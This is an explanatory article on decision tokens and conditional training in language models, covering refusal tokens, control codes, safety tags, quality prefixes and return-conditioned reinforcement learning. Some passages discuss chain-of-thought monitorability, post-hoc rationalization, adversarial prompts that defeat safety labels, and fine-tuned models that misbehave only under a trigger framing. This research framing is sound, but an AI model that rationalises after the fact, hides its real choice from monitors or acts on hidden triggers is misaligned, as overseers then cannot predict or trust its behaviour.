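# Training language models to commit to a decision before they write

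## Text generation and the idea of deciding first

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Ordinarily, a chatbot starts its reply without stating what sort of reply it will be. Some training methods teach the model to produce a short explicit choice first, and then the text that should carry it out. The choice may be a token that marks the reply as a refusal, a switch between answering at once and reasoning at length, or an outline of the people and events in a story. Researchers have proposed such choices as a way to control what a model writes and to see early what it is about to do. However, a model that commits early may write the rest of its reply to justify that choice.

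### One token at a time

Researchers call the pieces of text tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. At each step the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary; a program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a text as a product with one factor per token. For a reply y to a prompt x, that product is

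p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. In ordinary generation the model cannot delete a token, so a bad opening stays in the text, and the model can only write a correction after it.

The output also depends on how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, which a temperature setting first flattens or sharpens. With sampling, the same model may answer a question on one run and decline it on the next.

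Some entries in the vocabulary are special tokens that mark structure. One ends a reply, and others open the user's turn or the assistant's. Lambert explains that a chat template wraps each message in these tokens so that the model receives the whole conversation as one sequence. Developers can also add their own special tokens, and many explicit decisions take this form.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example prompts with good replies, and the model learns to imitate the replies. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each token of the example. Developers usually mask the prompt, which means leaving its tokens out of the loss, so that the model does not learn to predict what users write. With the prompt masked, the model learns to make a decision only if the decision is part of the reply, and learns only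 to follow it if it is part of the prompt.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with a reward instead of examples to copy. Lambert introduces it with a thermostat that switches a heater on or off, earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and learns a sensible rule by trial and error. In the usual set-up for language models, the prompt takes the place of the room's temperature, and the whole reply counts as one action. The reply gets one score at the end, often from a second model that has learned human preferences. Training then makes high-scoring replies more probable, although a single score doesn't show which of several hundred tokens earned it.

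### Splitting the choice from the text

Write c for the decision. The probability that a model produces both the decision and the text is

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

This is the same chain of factors as before, with c first. The left factor covers the choice and the right covers the writing.

Suppose a user asks who designed the old post office in a small invented town, and the model has only a faint trace of the answer. According to Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the model can either refuse or confabulate, which means confidently giving a wrong answer. Occasionally, an attempt to answer will be right. Suppose also that the model has two decision tokens, [decline] and [answer], and five possible replies.

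| Decision c | p(c given x) | Text y | p(y given x, c) | p(c, y given x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [decline] | 0.60 | I don't know. | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| [decline] | 0.60 | Sorry, I can't say. | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| [decline] | 0.60 | Unfortunately, I have no record of that. | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| [answer] | 0.40 | It was Anna Reyes. | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| [answer] | 0.40 | I think it was Anna Reyes. | 0.10 | 0.04 |

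A second model has no decision tokens but writes the same five replies with the same overall probabilities. Its first word is "It" with probability 0.36, "I" with 0.28, "Sorry" with 0.21 and "Unfortunately" with 0.15. This model still chooses between answering and declining, and it still declines 60% of the time under sampling, but it has no separate token for that choice. Its refusals begin with "I", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", and "I" can also begin an answer. After "I", the model is six times as likely to decline as to answer (0.24 against 0.04), and the next word determines which it does.

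Under greedy decoding, the two models give different answers. The model with decision tokens picks [decline], which has a probability of 0.60 against 0.40. The model without them picks "It", the most probable first word, and names Anna Reyes. Declining was more likely overall in both models, but in the second its probability was split among more first words. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of the same thing compete for a finite amount of probability, so a wording can be the most probable even when its meaning is not.

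An explicit c therefore lets an observer read the probability of refusal, 0.60 in the example, before the model writes any text. Without it, an observer needs a substitute. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and testing dialogue agents, uses the first token "I" as a proxy for refusal because so many stock refusals start that way. In the example, this proxy would catch 0.24 of the 0.60 and would also flag one of the answers as a refusal. A cleaner substitute is to present the choice as a menu. *General Decision Models* (2026) labels the options with letters and reads the model's next-token probabilities for those letters alone, which gives a probability for every option in a single pass through the network. Sampling a reply and matching it to an option instead gives a decision but no distribution, as *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026)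 points out.

The number is the probability that the model will produce [decline], not the probability that declining is right.

A decision token also gives an operator a place to intervene. The operator can put [answer] in front of the reply and let the model continue, or can move the cut-off. In *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), the model emits the refusal token whenever its probability exceeds a threshold that the user picks; with a threshold of 0.7, the model in the example would answer. Without a decision token, the nearest equivalent is to force the first word. This is crude, because forcing "Sorry" fixes the wording along with the choice, while forcing "I" leaves the choice open. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) works around this problem to keep a model's greedy refusals while sampling everything else at high temperature. The method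 decodes greedily and compares the growing text with a list of known refusal openings until none fits, so it has to continue past a bare "I".

The last gain is in training. With [decline] in front of it, the example reply "Sorry, I can't say" has a loss of −ln 0.60 for the decision plus −ln 0.35 for the text, or 0.51 plus 1.05. A developer can give the first term more weight, or attach a reward to it alone, to target how often the model declines rather than how it phrases a refusal. In the model without decision tokens, the total loss is still 1.56, but it has no separate term for the choice. The separation is not perfect, because the same network produces both probabilities and training on either shifts the other somewhat.

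The table assumes that the text will match the decision, but no equation guarantees this. A model can produce [decline] and then name an architect. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their token and an actual refusal is uncertain, so they judge refusals by the text. Ordinary opening words have the same weakness. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes replies that begin as a substantive answer and reverse course midway.

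### Who sets the decision, and what it decides

The same string, such as [decline], can enter a model's context in different ways. It can be a label attached to the data, where a person, a classifier or the document's origin supplies c for each training text. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model on such labels, which they called control codes, many of them taken from the website or collection a text came from. The model always receives a code and learns the distribution of text given that code, so it learns the right factor in the notation above but not the left.

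Once the model has learned from labelled data, a user can set c at inference, when the model produces text. If training puts c in the reply, the model predicts c itself, as with a refusal token. A threshold combines these two approaches, because the model supplies a probability and the user decides what to do with it.

The network computes p(y | x, c) from the same tokens whether the model sampled [answer] or an operator typed it, so the source of the decision doesn't affect the text that follows. The text does depend on how often similar questions appeared with that decision in training. If every similar question in the training data came with [decline], the model has seen no examples of such a question with [answer], and its estimate of p(y | x, c) is an extrapolation.

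Where a decision came from matters to anyone monitoring the model. A label in the data is only as reliable as the labeller, and a user's setting shows what the user wants, not what the model tends to do. Only a decision that the model predicted can indicate what the model was going to do.

Decisions also differ in what they fix, which can be an attribute, an action or a plan. An attribute is a property of the whole text, such as its tone, register or quality, and a text can have more or less of it. An action is what the reply does, such as answering, declining, or reasoning at length before answering. There are few possible actions, and they mostly exclude one another. A plan fixes content in some order, such as a list of entities to mention or the steps of an argument. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a coarser division between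 content control, or hard control, and attribute control, or soft control. Plans mostly fall under content control, while actions do not fit neatly under either. The categories also overlap in practice, and the codes that Keskar and colleagues used ranged from domains and styles to entities and plot points.

The advantages of an explicit c shrink as c gets longer. A single action token has one probability, which is easy to read. The probability of a forty-token plan is a product of forty factors, so any exact plan has a tiny probability, and many differently worded plans amount to the same one. Probability is then split among wordings of the plan instead of wordings of the reply. However, a plan constrains far more of the text than a single token does, and a reader can check it item by item.

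### What a decision could be good for

Controllability is how reliably setting the decision changes the text in the intended way. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) divides the idea into parts that most work on control takes for granted. An output is reachable from a given prompt if some setting produces it. A system is controllable over a set of outputs if all of them are reachable from every starting prompt. Calibration further requires that the output be a direct function of the setting. [decline] yields a refusal for the post-office question, which shows that a refusal is reachable from that prompt but not that it is reachable from others. Liang and colleagues add that the text must stay fluent, helpful and varied while it meets the condition, which rules out using one stock sentence per setting.

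Monitorability is how well an overseer, human or machine, can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its outputs. Most work on it concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines chain-of-thought monitorability as whether a monitor can use the reasoning to determine if the model is taking dangerous actions. The paper treats a model planning a safe response but producing a harmful one as a separate problem. A [decline] token followed by a full answer would be a small instance of that problem.

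*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows formally that this kind of monitoring also requires the reasoning to share information with the output beyond what the prompt already gives. If c takes the place of the reasoning, the shared information in the post-office example is about 0.97 bits, nearly the maximum for a two-way choice. For a prompt that the model always declines, it is zero, because a monitor with perfect knowledge of the model could have predicted the refusal from the prompt. Real overseers lack that knowledge, so the token may still be useful to them.

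Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what actually produced the decision. (The term is sometimes also used for factual consistency, the agreement between a summary and its source document.) Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and would fail a strict standard. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure proxies. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether someone who has read the explanation can guess the model's answers to similar questions better than someone who has seen only the original answer. Proxies can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language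 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still considers measuring faithfulness an open problem.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the decision process. It has causal faithfulness if the decision also depends on it, which requires the explanation to come before the decision. So if a model writes [decline] and then its reasons, those reasons can be faithful in the explanatory sense but not in the causal sense.

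Post-hoc rationalization is an explanation that justifies a decision already made but did not help produce it. It can occur even when a model writes its reasons before its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the term post-hoc reasoning for cases in which the answer is settled before the chain of thought begins. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) makes the related point that a model can generate text token by token and still fix its conclusion early, then build the justification. Internal pre-commitment is the corresponding state of the network, in which its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes from the prompt) already largely determine the answer before it writes any reasoning.

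This possibility complicates the split between choice and text. The right-hand factor, p(y | x, c), still depends on x, and when the network writes the reply, it can use the same activations that led it to produce c. The text might depend on the token, or both might depend on an earlier internal state, in which case the token indicates the choice but doesn't cause it. A reliable indicator is enough for a monitor, but a user who overrides the token needs it to be a cause. The evidence therefore has to show whether the text changes when only the decision is changed, whether the decision gives an overseer information that the prompt and the first few words do not, and whether the reasons that accompany the decision helped produce it.

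## Control codes and quality labels placed before the text

In 2019, people usually got a particular kind of text from a language model by writing an opening in that style for the model to continue. Keskar and colleagues instead trained a model, CTRL, to follow a label called a control code. CTRL had 1.63 billion parameters (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) and learned from 140 GB of text. They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the code for its domain at the front of each one. Nobody had to label the text by hand, because the codes came from its existing structure. Amazon reviews got one code, Wikipedia another, and posts from Reddit's topic forums got codes such as Horror, Legal and Diet. Reviews also carried their star ratings, and many web pages carried their addresses.

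Training is ordinary next-token prediction with the code c in the context at every step, so the model learns p(x | c), where x is the text. The code affects even the first token, so a user doesn't have to write any of the text. If the user does write an opening, the code changes what follows. After "A knife", the Horror code led to a scream and a spider, and the Reviews code led to a four-star review. Users could also invent a web address to use as a code. One for a CNN story about a US president meeting the British prime minister produced Bush and Blair when dated September 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. Gordon Brown was prime minister by September 2007, so the first pairing was wrong. The code selects a kind of text but doesn't affect whether the text is true. Codes also worked in some new combinations. The Politics code with a French title gave a French post,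 although Keskar and colleagues found no such example in the training data. The evidence is a set of printed samples, without a count of how often the text matched the code.

### Labelling text as good or bad

A code such as Reviews records where a text came from, which is only loosely related to its quality. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, put a judgement of quality before the text instead. They did this during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of general text. Their version of conditional training has five steps.

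1. Split each document into segments: sentences for prose, lines for computer code.
2. Run a scoring program that gives each segment a reward.
3. Put a "good" token before the segment if the reward reaches a threshold, and a "bad" token if it does not. Leave a random 1% of sentences without either.
4. Train as usual, predicting the control tokens along with the words.
5. To generate text, start with the good token and set the probability of both control tokens to zero from then on.

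The last step is necessary because the model has also learned to predict the labels. Without that step, it might write a bad token before its second sentence and then continue with text to match. For Python code, Korbak and colleagues blocked only the bad token, let the model write a good token before each line, and deleted the good tokens afterwards. Refusal tokens also rely on the model's ability to predict labels.

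The experiments covered three kinds of unwanted text. Detoxify, a classifier of online comments, scored toxic language. Scrubadub detected personal information such as names and phone numbers, and a third program checked Python code against PEP8, the language's style guide. A segment counted as good only if Scrubadub found no personal information or, for Python, if the checker found no style violations. For toxicity, the cut-off was an estimated probability of 0.00056. The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text.

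Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other ways of using the same scores.

| Objective | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Drop documents with a low average score and repeat the rest | Best or second-best scores, but the largest loss of capability on personal information and Python |
| Unlikelihood | Lower the probability of its tokens | Large improvement on toxicity, slight on the other two |
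| Reward-weighted regression | Give it less weight in the loss | Slight improvement, significant loss of capability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, but weigh it by how far the score exceeds a predicted score | Slight improvement, significant loss of capability |
| Conditional training | Keep it, behind a bad token | Best scores on toxicity and personal information, with little loss of capability on prose |

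The scores come from 4,096 samples per model, each at most 128 tokens long. Average toxicity fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training. The same program labelled the training text and scored the samples, so toxic text that it overlooks counts as a success.

Korbak and colleagues measured general capability by estimating how far each model's probabilities were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Conditional training was the only objective that no rival beat on both measures at once in any of the three tasks. It was also slightly better than ordinary training at predicting the last word of a passage. But it did worse than ordinary training on HumanEval, which tests whether generated programs work, and only filtering closed the gap.

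The labels worked better the earlier in training they were introduced. On personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth.

### What conditioning does to the probabilities

Write x for the prompt again, y for the reply and c for the label. The probability of getting both can be split with the label first, as before, or with the reply first:

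p(c | x) × p(y | x, c) = p(y | x) × p(c | x, y)

Dividing by p(c | x) gives Bayes' rule:

p(y | x, c) = p(y | x) × p(c | x, y) / p(c | x)

For a given prompt and label, the denominator is the same for every reply, so

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(y | x) p(c | x, y)

Conditioning reweights the replies the model would already have given by how likely each one is to earn the label. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes the result as the distribution that conditional training approximates, with the original probabilities coming from internet text and the weights from the scorer. Keskar and colleagues used the same rule in reverse to estimate which source a given text most resembles. The estimates were sensitive to small edits. Adding a full stop to "Global warming is a lie" changed the top source from a forum for simple explanations to one for unpopular opinions.

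Suppose 20% of a base model's outputs are toxic, and the labeller is right 90% of the time on both toxic and harmless text.

| | All outputs | Labelled good | Labelled bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 20% | 2% | 18% |
| Harmless | 80% | 72% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | 74% | 26% |

Of the outputs labelled "good", 2 in 74 (about 2.7%) are toxic, so conditioning on "good" cuts the toxicity rate to roughly a seventh of its original level. Conditioning on "bad" raises it to 18 in 26, or 69%.

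The remaining 2.7% is toxic text that the labeller marked good, so more training on the same labels will not remove it. A labeller that was right 99% of the time would bring it down to about 0.25%. The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across kinds of text. Suppose that all the toxic text labelled good consists of veiled insults that the labeller never catches. Conditioning would then make these insults more common, raising them from 2% of the base model's outputs to 2.7% of the conditioned model's. The 8% of outputs that are harmless but labelled bad mostly disappear, and if they are all in one dialect or on one topic, the model will rarely write in that dialect or on that topic.

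Reweighting also can't produce a reply that has zero probability under the base model, however good that reply would be. It can't make any reply more than 1/p(c | x) times as probable, because p(c | x, y) is at most 1. In the example that limit is 1/0.74, or about 1.35, so rare replies stay rare. A label earned by only the best 1% of outputs could make a reply up to 100 times as probable, but the model would have far fewer examples of that label to learn from.

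Korbak sees an advantage in staying close to human text. Reward models, networks trained to predict human judgements, have errors that a model trained to maximise reward can exploit. A model that stays close to what people write is less likely to do something nobody would think of. The arithmetic gives this some support, since conditioning on "good" makes a wrongly approved reply at most 1.35 times as common, while searching for the highest reward has no such limit.

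All of this describes an ideal, which a real network only approximates.

### Tags for harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) put the label inside the text rather than before it, and only in text that a safety scorer had flagged. While training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they inserted copies of a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in each unsafe segment, amounting to 5% of the segment's length. Safe text never contained the token, so the model learned to expect it wherever the content was unsafe, and the token's probability became a running estimate of harm. An overseer can use this estimate because it comes from the model rather than from a user.

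Maini and colleagues use the harmfulness tag in a procedure called Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial texts going at once, extends each with likely next tokens, and retains the most probable results. Before that last step, Safe Beam Search discards the half of the extended texts for which the model gives the tag the highest probability of coming next. Because this check only compares the candidates with each other, it keeps the less harmful half even when all of them are harmful.

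To test how durable the effect was, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety but tend to weaken a model's refusals. Afterwards, a model with standard pretraining complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model with all of their measures complied with about 8.4%. The tags account for only part of this difference, because the team had also rewritten harmful web pages with explanations of the harm and added refusal dialogues and texts on ethics. Those changes alone lowered the figure to 20.0%, and the tags and the search account for the rest.

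When they introduced the tags only during later instruction tuning, the figure was about 30%. They conclude that the tags must be present from pretraining onwards. But they describe that comparison model's pretraining as standard, so part of the difference may come from the rewritten data rather than the timing of the tags.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing directly. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text and adding the tags and rewritten data at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. With Safe Beam Search, adding them at the beginning gave the safest models at each stage of training. With ordinary sampling, which doesn't use the tag, adding them after 20% or 60% gave the safest base and instruction-tuned models, and 20% was safest after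 fine-tuning on mathematics.

Sam and colleagues also trained probes to tell safe text from harmful text using the models' activations. The probes did best on models that had seen tags from the start, which fits the idea that long exposure makes the tag's probability more reliable. But against adversarial suffixes, strings of text optimised to break a particular model, Safe Beam Search worked best with a later start, at 20% or 60%. An early start also made the search refuse harmless requests slightly more often. Starting earlier also means more safety data in total, which complicates the comparison, although Sam and colleagues note that more of this data did not consistently produce safer models.

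### Quality labels compared with written critiques

A label can also mark degrees of quality. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a judge model score each training document on its style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency, then give it an overall grade from 1 to 5 and write a critique of one or two sentences. One version of the method uses a label on a five-step scale from low to high as the prefix, and the other uses the critique. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to act on a stated reward.

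Cui and colleagues kept the prefix in the pretraining loss, so their models learned to predict the grade as well as the text that follows. At test time, the model receives a prefix describing the desired quality. For the critique version, another language model writes that prefix by describing excellent work in the subject.

For their main comparison, they continued training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on about 106 billion tokens of mixed text, adding prefixes only to the mathematics and code, about 15% of the data. They trained a control model on the same text without prefixes. They tested the control model both with and without the prefixes to separate the effect of training from that of a helpful prompt, so the first two columns of figures below come from the same model with different prompts.

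| Benchmark | Control, label prefixes | Control, critique prefixes | Trained with labels | Trained with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.7 | 29.7 | 41.2 | 59.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 39.6 | 48.7 | 51.6 | 46.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.2 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 54.9 |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 46.8 | 49.6 | 53.1 | 55.7 |

Critiques may have an advantage over labels mostly because they are better prompts. Models trained with critiques scored 2.6 points higher on average than models trained with labels, which Cui and colleagues take as evidence for richer feedback. But critique prefixes also raised the control model's average by 2.8 points over label prefixes, without any training on critiques. Compared with the control given the same kind of prefix, training with labels gained 6.3 points and training with critiques gained 6.1. The difference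 also varied widely by task, with critiques far ahead on school mathematics and behind on competition mathematics.

Both versions clearly beat the control. Cui and colleagues report that models trained with the labels reached the same performance with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the computation used by the judge. The gains held in most tests on 12-billion-parameter models that had already been trained on 12 or 18 trillion tokens. After 18 trillion tokens, the labels raised the score on HumanEval by 10.3 points but lowered it by 4.7 on MBPP, another programming test.

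In supervised fine-tuning, the average gains were only 0.8 to 1.7 points. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the data, which people had already selected for quality. The reweighting formula also predicts small gains in this case, because if nearly every document would get a high label, p(c | x, y) is nearly constant and conditioning changes little.

Without a label prefix, a label-trained model performed about as well as the control. The runs with and without the label use the same network, so this is good evidence that the label causes the improvement. It also means that the model loses the improvement when the label is left out.

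### When the label is missing

For a quality label, losing the benefit is a nuisance. For a safety label it could be dangerous, because the model has trained on the bad text and can still produce it. With no label, the probability of a reply is a mixture:

p(y | x) = p(good | x) × p(y | x, good) + p(bad | x) × p(y | x, bad)

In the earlier example, the toxic share is 0.74 × 2.7% + 0.26 × 69%, or 20%, the same as before labelling, because labelling sorted the toxic text without removing any. The proportions of the mixture also depend on the prompt. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, point out that a model without a label has to infer one from the context, which leaves the choice to whoever writes the context. If a hostile prompt raised the weight on the "bad" label from 0.26 to 0.90 and changed nothing else, 63% of the replies would be toxic.

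A real network may not follow this sum, particularly if it has rarely seen unlabelled text. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a "quarantine" token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave where this token appears and behave well elsewhere. They next fine-tuned the model on harmful financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). They then removed the token and asked the model for advice.

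The model gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned on the same prompts but not trained on the explanatory documents. For other kinds of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The label therefore prevented more than half of the bad behaviour without the token, but only when the documents had given it a meaning. Prompts that resembled the training prompts still brought back more of the behaviour, even without the token. The benefit also did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters. Inoculation prompting, a simpler method that adds a plain-language request for the bad behaviour during fine-tuning and removes the request afterwards, left less harmful advice and about as much of the other misbehaviour.

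Ordinary wording in a prompt can also trigger behavior learned in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The models seemed well behaved in standard tests, but when the test prompt had a similar educational framing, they gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, and much more often on some questions. GPT-4o models with the same training hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%. A developer who tests only without the framing could miss the problem.

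A determined user can still get some of the bad text out of a model when the good token is in place. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts to provoke bad text from their models, and used the successful prompts as examples for the next round. On toxicity and personal information, the conditionally trained models did up to ten times better than ordinary ones after ten rounds, but their scores were still getting worse, with no sign of levelling off.

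The alternative to labelling bad text is to delete it, but the evidence for deletion is mixed. When Maini and colleagues trained only on the safest documents, compliance with harmful requests rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. They suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Sam and colleagues likewise found that the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of their four. Deletion looks better when the aim is to remove knowledge. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models trained without medical text could still reliably recognise it, and removing individual tokens rather than whole documents made it easier to train the models to refuse medical questions. The paper's explanation is that familiar material is easy to tell from unfamiliar material, whereas toxic text mostly uses ordinary words in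 a different way.

Castillo and colleagues keep the varied training text and try to protect the label. In their 3-billion-parameter model, a separate part of the network processes the labels outside the text sequence, and the part that generates text can use the result but can't change it. Instead of good and bad tokens, they use 844 features that describe what a passage contains, extracted from another model's activations. When an attacker added text to the user's request to make the model drop a feature the researchers had set, the model kept 92% of the feature's measured strength. Two other models of similar size, which had received the instruction in their prompts, kept 26% and 19%.

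Much of that difference may come from training rather than from the separate channel, because an older model that they fine-tuned to follow such instructions kept 85%. The channel's advantage was clearer against attacks that optimised the input numerically, where it kept 81% and the fine-tuned models kept 33% to 42%. However, annotating enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself. When no user sets the features, the model predicts them from the text so far, so the context can influence them again. Castillo and colleagues expect that exploiting this would require access to the model's internals.

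## Prefixes that ask for a high reward

A quality label gives a whole text one of a few fixed values. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes many actions and collects rewards as it goes, so the equivalent label is the reward still to come, a number that changes over time. In 2019, researchers began giving models that number as an input. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) calls the approach reinforcement learning via supervised learning. It has four steps.

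1. Record an agent acting. Each recording, or trajectory, lists the states the agent observed, the actions it took and the rewards it received.
2. At each step, add up the rewards from there to the end. This sum is the return.
3. Train a model to predict the recorded action from the state and the return, p(action | state, return).
4. To use the model, put in a high return and take the action it predicts.

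The model can learn from every recording, good or bad, because a clumsy trajectory is still a correct example of how to get a low return. The agent also doesn't have to act during training, which helps when acting is expensive or dangerous.

### The loop in Decision Transformer

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of network that language models use. They wrote each trajectory as a repeating sequence of return, state and action, and trained the network to predict the actions. The returns were in the input but not in the loss, so the model learned to follow the prefix but not to predict it, as CTRL did with its control codes.

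Suppose an operator wants 10 points in a game. The model receives a return of 10 and the opening state, and outputs an action. The action earns 3 points and leads to a new state. A program then subtracts the 3 points, because in training the number was always the reward still to come. The model next receives a return of 7 with the new state, and this repeats until the game ends.

In one test, the agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third. It got a reward at the door only if it had taken the key. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 random walks. A random walk succeeded only 3.1% of the time, but the model succeeded 94.6% of the time when they requested success. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, succeeded 13.3% of the time.

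The Decision Transformer paper also tested withholding all reward until the final step, which is how most language models are scored. On recordings of a simulated hopping robot, Decision Transformer's score barely changed, from 107.6 to 107.3, while CQL's fell from 111.0 to 9.0.

In a variant of the key task, the model itself had to predict the return. Its estimate of success changed at events such as picking up the key. The return can therefore be either a request set by the operator or a forecast made by the model.

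### How much the transformer contributes

Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with a plain two-layer network that received only the current state and the target. They compared methods on twelve recorded datasets of simulated robots running, hopping and walking, using a scale on which random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Copy all recordings | 39.6 |
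| Copy the best 10% of recordings | 56.2 |
| Two-layer network with a reward target | 54.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 57.0 |
| CQL | 63.0 |

The transformer adds about two points here. Requesting a target score adds fifteen over copying all the recordings, but copying the best tenth does just as well, so the target may work mostly by picking out the good recordings. Another result also suggests this. In one set of recordings, half came from a mediocre walker and half from an expert. Requesting a score of 100 produced about 70, and requesting 110 produced about 105. The model could imitate either walker but nothing in between, so an operator would have to find the useful settings by trial.

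On other tasks the control was much smoother. Chen and colleagues report that requested and obtained returns were highly correlated on every task where they varied the target, and nearly identical on some. They also found that a small network did worse than the transformer on Atari video games. Copying only the best tenth of the data did badly on Atari when there was little data. It scored 28.5 on Breakout, against 267.5 for Decision Transformer, presumably because it discarded most of an already small sample.

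The contents of the prefix can matter more than the choice of network. When Emmons and colleagues gave their small network a goal to reach instead of a reward, its average score rose from 25.6 to 53.5 on mazes and from 1.0 to 54.0 on kitchen chores. Specifying a goal requires knowing what the reward is for.

### Requesting a lucky result

The probability that the model learns is the reweighting formula for quality labels again, with actions in place of replies:

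p(action | state, return) ∝ p(action | state) × p(return | state, action)

The first factor is how often the recorded agent took the action, and the second is how often that action led to the requested return. Neither factor is the action's average return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows what can go wrong, using the example of a choice between two gambles and a safe option. In the recordings, the agent picks each of the three options a third of the time.

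| Action | Possible returns | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | 5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
| Small gamble | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
| Safe option | always 1 | 1 |

The safe option is best. If we request the top return, 5, the model picks the large gamble every time, because all the recordings that end with a 5 (1/3 × 1/2, or one in six) are large gambles. It loses 5 on average, while picking at random would lose only 2.17.

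| Return requested | Action selected | Average return obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Large gamble | −5 |
| 1 | Safe option 2/3, small gamble 1/3 | −0.17 |
| −6 | Small gamble | −2.5 |
| −15 | Large gamble | −5 |

Requesting the best possible result leads to the same action as requesting the worst. No target makes the model take the safe option every time. Requesting 1 comes closest, but a third of the recordings that end with a 1 are small gambles that won, so the model still gambles a third of the time.

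As Paster and colleagues explain, selecting recordings by their return throws out the losing plays, so the large gamble always wins in the recordings that remain. More data can't fix this, because the probabilities in the table are already exact.

A coarser request doesn't help either. If a "good" label covered every positive return, the model would pick the safe option half the time and each gamble a quarter of the time, for an average of −1.375. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a version in which the model conditions on success, and the probability of success grows exponentially with reward. That also produces risk-seeking behaviour. In the simplest form, where the probability of success is proportional to e raised to the reward, the model would pick the large gamble about 95% of the time.

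### When the request works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved that the method recovers the best policy, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, under these conditions:

- The same action in the same state always has the same result. The starting state can still be random.
- The requested return occurs in the recordings from every starting state.
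- The request equals the best return achievable from that starting state.
- The operator subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives.

They also bound the damage when results are only nearly certain. Let ε be the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, α the share of recordings that reach the target, and H the number of steps, with each reward between 0 and 1. The average return falls short of the request by at most

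ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

With ε = 0.001 and H = 10, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10 if a tenth of the recordings reach the target. If only one in a hundred reaches it, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing. So a high target weakens the guarantee even when luck has very little effect.

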